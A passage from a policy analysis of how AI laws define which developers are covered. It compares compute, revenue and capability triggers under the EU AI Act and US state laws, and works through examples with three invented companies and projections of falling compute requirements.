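Congress can also write a law's requirements in full and let an official determine when they take effect. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), importers challenged a tariff law that let sugar, coffee, hides and a few other goods enter the country duty-free. The president had to suspend this exemption for any country whose tariffs on American goods he considered "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". The Supreme Court held that he was not making law, because Congress had already set the tariffs that would then apply and he only determined that the event triggering them had occurred.

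An AI law could use this structure for a capability trigger. Congress might require every developer above 10^26 operations to protect its models against theft, starting 90 days after the Secretary of Commerce finds that some model can carry out a major cyberattack unaided. Developers would know in advance from the compute figure whether the requirement would cover them, and the finding would set the start date. They couldn't predict that date, and they could sue over whether the Secretary had enough evidence. But whether duties were "unreasonable" in *Field* was also a matter of opinion, which suggests that the named fact can require a good deal of judgment.

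### The federal campaign against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws he considers too burdensome. It created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department and raised the prospect of withholding federal funds from states. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the government has to persuade a court to do so. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes how the government might argue that a state law forces models to give untrue answers, compels companies to speak, or interferes with interstate commerce.

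So far, the government has mostly targeted other kinds of law. A federal proposal in July 2026 singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" that the state had already repealed (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). In August, the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on technology that makes fake nude images (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). No suit appears to challenge how SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 defines who is covered.

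The argument about untrue answers hardly applies to those three laws, which do not regulate bias. A compelled speech challenge is a more serious threat, because all three require companies to publish documents about risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court reached that result even though the law applied only to companies with at least $100 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, a trigger much like SB 53's. California could reply that a safety framework describes a company's own precautions and requires no opinion on a political controversy.

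The commerce argument applies more directly to the triggers. SB 53 counts computation and revenue from anywhere in the world, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California law merely because it affected farmers in other states. A size threshold is more vulnerable if it favors local companies. Massachusetts once gave better sales rights to wineries producing no more than 30,000 gallons a year, which included every winery in the state. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in *Family Winemakers of California v. Jenkins* (2010).

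Most developers above California's $500 million threshold are based in California, so the threshold is hard to portray as protectionism. Few, if any, are based in New York or Illinois. Opponents there could cite the Massachusetts case, but both states can answer that they copied their figure from California.

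## Can triggers be combined, and do they hold up if AI moves faster or slower than expected?

Most AI laws combine triggers, because one condition can make up for another's weaknesses. The effect on legal certainty depends on whether a company has to meet both conditions or only one for the law to apply, and on how vague each condition is.

### "And" and "or"

Adding a condition to a law with "and" can only narrow its scope, while adding one with "or" can only widen it. Suppose 40 companies have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and 100 AI companies have more than $500 million in revenue, with 15 companies in both groups. A law that requires both conditions covers 15 companies, and a law that requires at least one covers 40 + 100 − 15 = 125.

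An "or" test is also easier for an authority to prove than an "and" test, and harder for a company to avoid. If the authority has a 90 percent chance of proving each of two conditions, and the chances are independent, it has an 81 percent chance of proving both but a 99 percent chance of proving at least one. To avoid an "or" test, a company must stay below both thresholds rather than just one.

Joining two exact conditions with "and" or "or" creates little uncertainty, since a company only has two numbers to check. The choice of word matters more when one condition is exact and the other is vague, such as "more than 10^26 operations" and "dangerous capabilities". If the law uses "and", companies below 10^26 know that it does not cover them. Only companies above the figure have to interpret the vague condition, and these are the largest developers, who can best afford lawyers. If the law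 uses "or", companies above 10^26 know that they are covered, and smaller ones have to interpret the vague condition.

Under the EU AI Act, either high-impact capabilities or a Commission designation is enough to meet the trigger, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The three US state laws impose their heavier duties only when two numerical conditions are both met.

### Compute as a filter for capability tests

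In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) propose using compute only as an initial filter. Every developer above the threshold would have to notify the authority, test its model and assess the risks. The results would determine which safeguards the model needs. They argue that a crude trigger should start the cheaper and less definitive duties, while costly and lasting ones should wait for better evidence. Some precautions, such as protecting a model against theft, could start at the compute threshold if the developer could drop them once tests showed they were unnecessary.

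Using a compute filter before a capability test lets some duties begin before anyone knows what the model can do. It also reduces false alarms. Suppose there are 500 models, 10 of them dangerous, and the test wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless models. Testing all 500 would wrongly flag about 25. If the filter first removed all but 40 models, 9 of them dangerous, the test would wrongly flag one or two, but one dangerous model would go untested.

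A developer above the threshold can budget for the tests in advance, but not for the safeguards that the results might require. If testing costs $2 million and the strictest safeguards cost $50 million, the developer knows only that it will spend between $2 million and $52 million.

Heim and Koessler consider the EU AI Act mostly consistent with their proposal, but it matches only loosely. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP has all the duties from the start, including risk mitigation, and can remove them only by successfully rebutting the model's classification. Heim and Koessler hoped that the EU's codes of practice would tie particular safeguards to test results. In California, each large developer sets out the capability stage in its own safety framework.

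Legislators could also merge size and capability into one number. "Effective compute" adjusts a model's training compute for improvements in training methods. If a developer uses 4 × 10^24 operations to train a model that would have taken 10^26 with older methods, the model's effective compute is 10^26. Heim and Koessler call the measure highly promising but advise regulators not to use it yet, because researchers have not agreed how to measure performance or when in a model's life to do so. Developers can also only forecast effective compute before training, so the measure loses the main advantage of training compute.

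### A size test now and a capability definition later

The August 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) starts with two size tests, 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in yearly training costs, and a developer must meet both. The regulator would review the compute figure on a fixed cycle. It would also adopt, "in time", a workable capability-based definition of a frontier model, with technical help from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

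Starting with numbers and switching to tests later postpones the uncertainty. A developer can rely on the numbers today, but a company planning a three-year investment can't tell which will apply when it finishes. The switch might also never happen, just as nothing replaced the stopgap figure in Executive Order 14110 before President Trump revoked the order.

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, wants Congress to act sooner and direct CAISI to develop her capability-based definition in consultation with the private sector. She worries that the definitions in different laws will otherwise diverge. A single federal definition would give developers one text to check, though they would have to check it again after every update.

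Legal certainty would depend largely on which models each update applied to. If CAISI published a definition every January for training runs that start in July or later, a developer would know the applicable tests before committing its chips. If each new definition instead applied to any model released after its publication, a developer could spend nine months training a model and then have to meet a definition that did not exist when training began.

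### Three invented developers

Company A trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and had $2 billion in revenue last year. Company B trains one with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and had $50 million in revenue last year. Company C had $900 million in revenue last year and makes a near-frontier model with only 4 × 10^24 FLOP, by distilling a larger model that another company trained. None of them has affiliates, and C has no other large model.

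Under a pure capability test, a law might cover any model that can solve at least 60 percent of 200 hacking tasks. It would then cover A's model, which solves 72 percent, and C's, which solves 64 percent, but not B's, which solves 55 percent. B's model does worse than C's despite using 50 times the compute, which is extreme but possible. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers differ by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they need for a given capability.

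| Rules | Company | Covered? | When it would know | What it could dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A | Yes, with full duties | Before training | Very little |
| EU AI Act | B | Yes, with full duties | Before training | Whether its model has high-impact capabilities |
| EU AI Act | C | Basic duties only, unless its model matches the best or the Commission designates it | After testing, or when the Commission decides | What counts as matching, and how much its market reach matters |
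| California SB 53 | A | Yes, upper tier | Before training for compute, by January 1 for revenue | Very little |
| California SB 53 | B | Yes, lower tier | Before training for compute, by January 1 for revenue | Very little, unless an investor might count as an affiliate |
| California SB 53 | C | No | Before training | Nothing |
| Capability test | A | Yes | After training | Very little |
| Capability test | B | No | After training | Nothing, but the authority could ask for a retest |
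| Capability test | C | Yes | After training | Whether its score is above 60 percent only by chance |

Under California's rules, all three companies can tell before they train anything whether they are covered, but the rules leave out C, whose model is better at hacking than B's. The capability test sorts the models by hacking ability, but none of the companies can know its result in advance. With 200 tasks, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so only A's result is clear.

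Under the EU's rules, B has the heaviest burden relative to its size. It has a reasonable case for rebuttal because its model is well behind A's. But as Orrick points out, B may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, when it would have only forecasts to support its case. In California, B would have only the light duties of the lower tier.

If California changed "and" to "or" in its test for the heavier duties, those duties would apply to B, C and every other company that had $500 million in revenue and trained even a small foundation model. ARI's test would cover A and B. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in computing, so B's run would have cost about $140 million, above ARI's $100 million threshold. ARI's test would not cover C, however much it spent, because it used too little compute.

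### How fast the compute requirement falls

If the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years

compute needed = original compute ÷ r^t.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year (r = 3), an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, in two years. That is just above the EU threshold and about a ninth of the American one.

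Three is a cautious figure for r. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a factor of roughly 2 to 6. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research nonprofit that favors halting the development of advanced AI, estimates how quickly others match an existing ability with less compute. Its estimate is 60 or 16, depending on how the data are weighted. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) is 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

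Ho says the estimates differ so much partly because developers of leading models often keep their compute secret and because benchmarks become too easy before they can reveal a long trend. One of his earlier papers assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic argued that this could have made its estimate up to nine times too high. None of the estimates fully captures improvements in reinforcement learning and other training after the original run.

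AI progress may have sped up recently. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses figures OpenAI published on how well 13 of its models predict the company's own code. It finds that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs also reduce the error, so this finding does not directly give a value for r, but it makes planning only for the slow case risky for legislators.

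### The same example two years later

Suppose that two years from now, three new companies build models exactly as capable as today's A, B and C. The table shows how much compute each new model would need.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | To match A's model (3 × 10^26 today) | To match B's model (2 × 10^26 today) | To match C's model (4 × 10^24 today) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 2 | 7.5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
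| By a factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| By a factor of 10 | 3 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

California's threshold would miss all three newcomers even in the slow case. The EU's presumption would still cover the newcomers that matched A and B if the requirement fell by a factor of 2 or 3 a year, but it would cover none of the three if the requirement fell by a factor of 10. The newcomer that matched C would then be below even 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's indicative figure for any general-purpose model.

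The hacking test would still cover the same abilities, so it would apply to newcomers that matched A and C however fast AI had advanced. The result of the EU's comparison with the most advanced models would depend on that speed. After two slow years, A's present ability might still be close to the best, and a newcomer whose model matched it could qualify for the full duties. After two fast years, that ability would be far behind, so the newcomer would probably not face the full duties, even though its model could do everything that A's does now.

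### Which triggers start too late, too early or for too many

| Trigger | If progress is fast | If progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | Too late, or never, for cheap models that match today's best, and for too many large companies | Stays close to the frontier for longer |
| Over $500 million in revenue | Too late for a new company whose models improve faster than its sales | Too early for a company whose sales grow while its models barely improve |
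| Fixed score on a capability test | For many developers within a short time | When a model reaches the score, which may be never |
| Comparison with the best models | Stops covering a dangerous model once much better ones exist | For too many, as other developers catch up with the leaders |
| Fixed date | Too late | Too early |

A fixed compute threshold can be both too broad and too narrow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. Many of them may be unremarkable by then, while smaller models with abilities that worry legislators today stay below the threshold. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would cover a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year, but it would rise even as dangerous abilities required less compute. If A's run is the largest today and the largest run grows fivefold a year, this threshold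 will be 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP in two years, which is 10 to 250 times the compute needed by then to match A's model.

If many developers have models above a fixed test score, the authority may not have enough staff to supervise them all. This is a different kind of problem, because the law can still be covering the right developers. If the score marks a real danger and 300 developers have a model above it, all 300 have a dangerous model. Raising the score would exempt some of them without making their models any safer.

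Yearly reviews such as California's may be too slow to correct a compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, the threshold can become ten times too high between reviews, and the legislature still has to act on the review's recommendation. Heim and Koessler recommended a review at least every couple of months. At the same rate, the compute needed would fall by about a third in two months. But the threshold could then change in the middle of a training run, so frequent reviews would give developers less certainty.

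ARI would give the regulator early warning instead. Covered developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI has taken over their own research, and report any material change within four business days. The regulator could then see that its normal review cycle was too slow. Because only developers already covered would report, the regulator would get no warning about a company like C.

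Reviewing a compute threshold would not keep it useful if the compute needed for a given capability kept falling long enough. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip. A chip that carries out 10^14 operations per second completes about 3 × 10^21 in a year, roughly a hundred-thousandth of A's training compute. If the compute needed fell tenfold each year, then five years from now a year-long run on that chip could train a model with A's present ability. If it fell threefold each year, reaching that point would take more than ten years. This long extrapolation may be too pessimistic, because Ho describes evidence that some of the most important improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

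### Fixed dates at either speed

A fixed date is equally certain whether AI advances quickly or slowly, but the date may no longer suit the technology. Illinois's independent audits start on January 1, 2028, about 13 months from now. If the compute needed to match A's model falls tenfold a year, it will be about 2.5 × 10^25 operations by then, and some companies with models that good will not need an audit because they fall below the 10^26 threshold. If the compute needed only halves each year, it will still be about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold will still cover models that good when the audits start.

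If AI progresses slowly, companies can argue that a duty's start date is premature because the danger hasn't appeared. Legislators may agree to a delay, as the EU's did when its technical standards were late. A three-year law could also expire before the models it was written for exist.

A date can work better as a backstop than as the only trigger. Suppose a duty to protect models against theft began on January 1, 2029, or earlier if an official found that some model could carry out a major cyberattack. The duty would then start sooner if AI advanced quickly, and slow progress would not delay it past that date.

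The perplexity limits proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist depend on safety research instead of dates. As Kaplan describes them, a laboratory could cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. The laboratory would have to wait if capabilities rose quickly, but it might reach the milestone before the limit if they rose slowly. It could not predict how long a wait would last, because research results can't be scheduled.

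### Advance rulings

An advance ruling is an authority's binding answer to a question about something a company plans to do. Tax authorities give such rulings regularly, but no frontier AI law appears to offer one. The closest equivalent in the EU is in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which says that developers are expected to "informally collaborate with the AI Office's technical staff". The AI Office is the Commission department that supervises these developers, but advice from its staff would not stop the Commission from taking a different view later.

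Advance rulings would help most with questions about counting and ownership. B could ask California whether an investor with 30 percent of its shares is an affiliate, since the shareholding is known before training starts. C could not get an equally useful answer about whether its next model will match the best ones, because an authority could only tell C what result would bring the model into scope.

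A ruling should bind the authority only if the company described its plans accurately. Publishing rulings would help other developers, but there are so few large developers that removing the company's name might not hide who asked.

### Safe harbors

A safe harbor protects a company from liability if the company meets a stated condition. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes one in SB 315. The state agency must list federal rules at least as strict as its own. A developer counts as complying with the matching part of the Illinois Act if it declares its intent to rely on a listed rule and then complies with that rule. Unlike similar provisions in California and New York, this one requires the federal rules to include independent audits.

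This makes it easier for A to know how to comply, but it doesn't help a company that is unsure whether the law covers it. Such a company needs a safe harbor from the trigger itself. For example, the EU could promise not to designate any model that was trained with less than 10^24 FLOP and has fewer than 10,000 business users. Thousands of small developers could then ignore the vague half of the EU's "or" test. The promise wouldn't help C, which used 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

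Fast progress would make such a promise dangerous. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold each year, then in two years a developer could use 10^24 FLOP to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. The promise would therefore need an end date, though perhaps it could still protect models whose training had already begun.

### Grace periods

A grace period gives a company time to comply after it crosses a threshold. Once the audits begin, Illinois will give a company that newly qualifies as a large frontier developer 90 days before its audit duty starts, according to Morrison Foerster. A company that passes $500 million in revenue during 2028 would enter the upper tier on January 1, 2029. Its audit duty would start on April 1, so it wouldn't have to hire an auditor before knowing its 2028 revenue.

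Grace periods suit reports and audits better than security measures, because a thief can copy a model in far less than 90 days. Ninety days is also enough time for the compute needed for a given ability to fall by more than 40 percent, if it falls tenfold each year. A legislature could therefore require security measures from the first day of a large training run and allow three months for reports and audits.

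### Published test methods

An authority can make a capability trigger more certain by publishing how it will run the test, even if it keeps the tasks secret. The most useful details include the tools and computing budget the model gets, the number of attempts, and what happens when a score is too close to the threshold to give a clear result.

That last detail would decide whether the law covered the invented companies B and C. With a margin of error of 7 points, B's true success rate could be as high as 62 percent and C's as low as 57. If the law covered only models whose whole range was above 60 percent, it would cover A alone. If it covered every model whose range reached 60 percent, it would cover all three. Neither rule would make the test more precise, but knowing which one applied would let a developer decide before training how much room to leave for measurement error.

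The authority would also have to keep the same version of the test for a set period. A developer whose training takes nine months needs a version that will still apply at the end, so a 12-month freeze would suit that developer. If AI advanced quickly, however, most new models might pass the old test before the year was over. The authority could then announce a harder version early and apply it only to training runs that had not yet begun.
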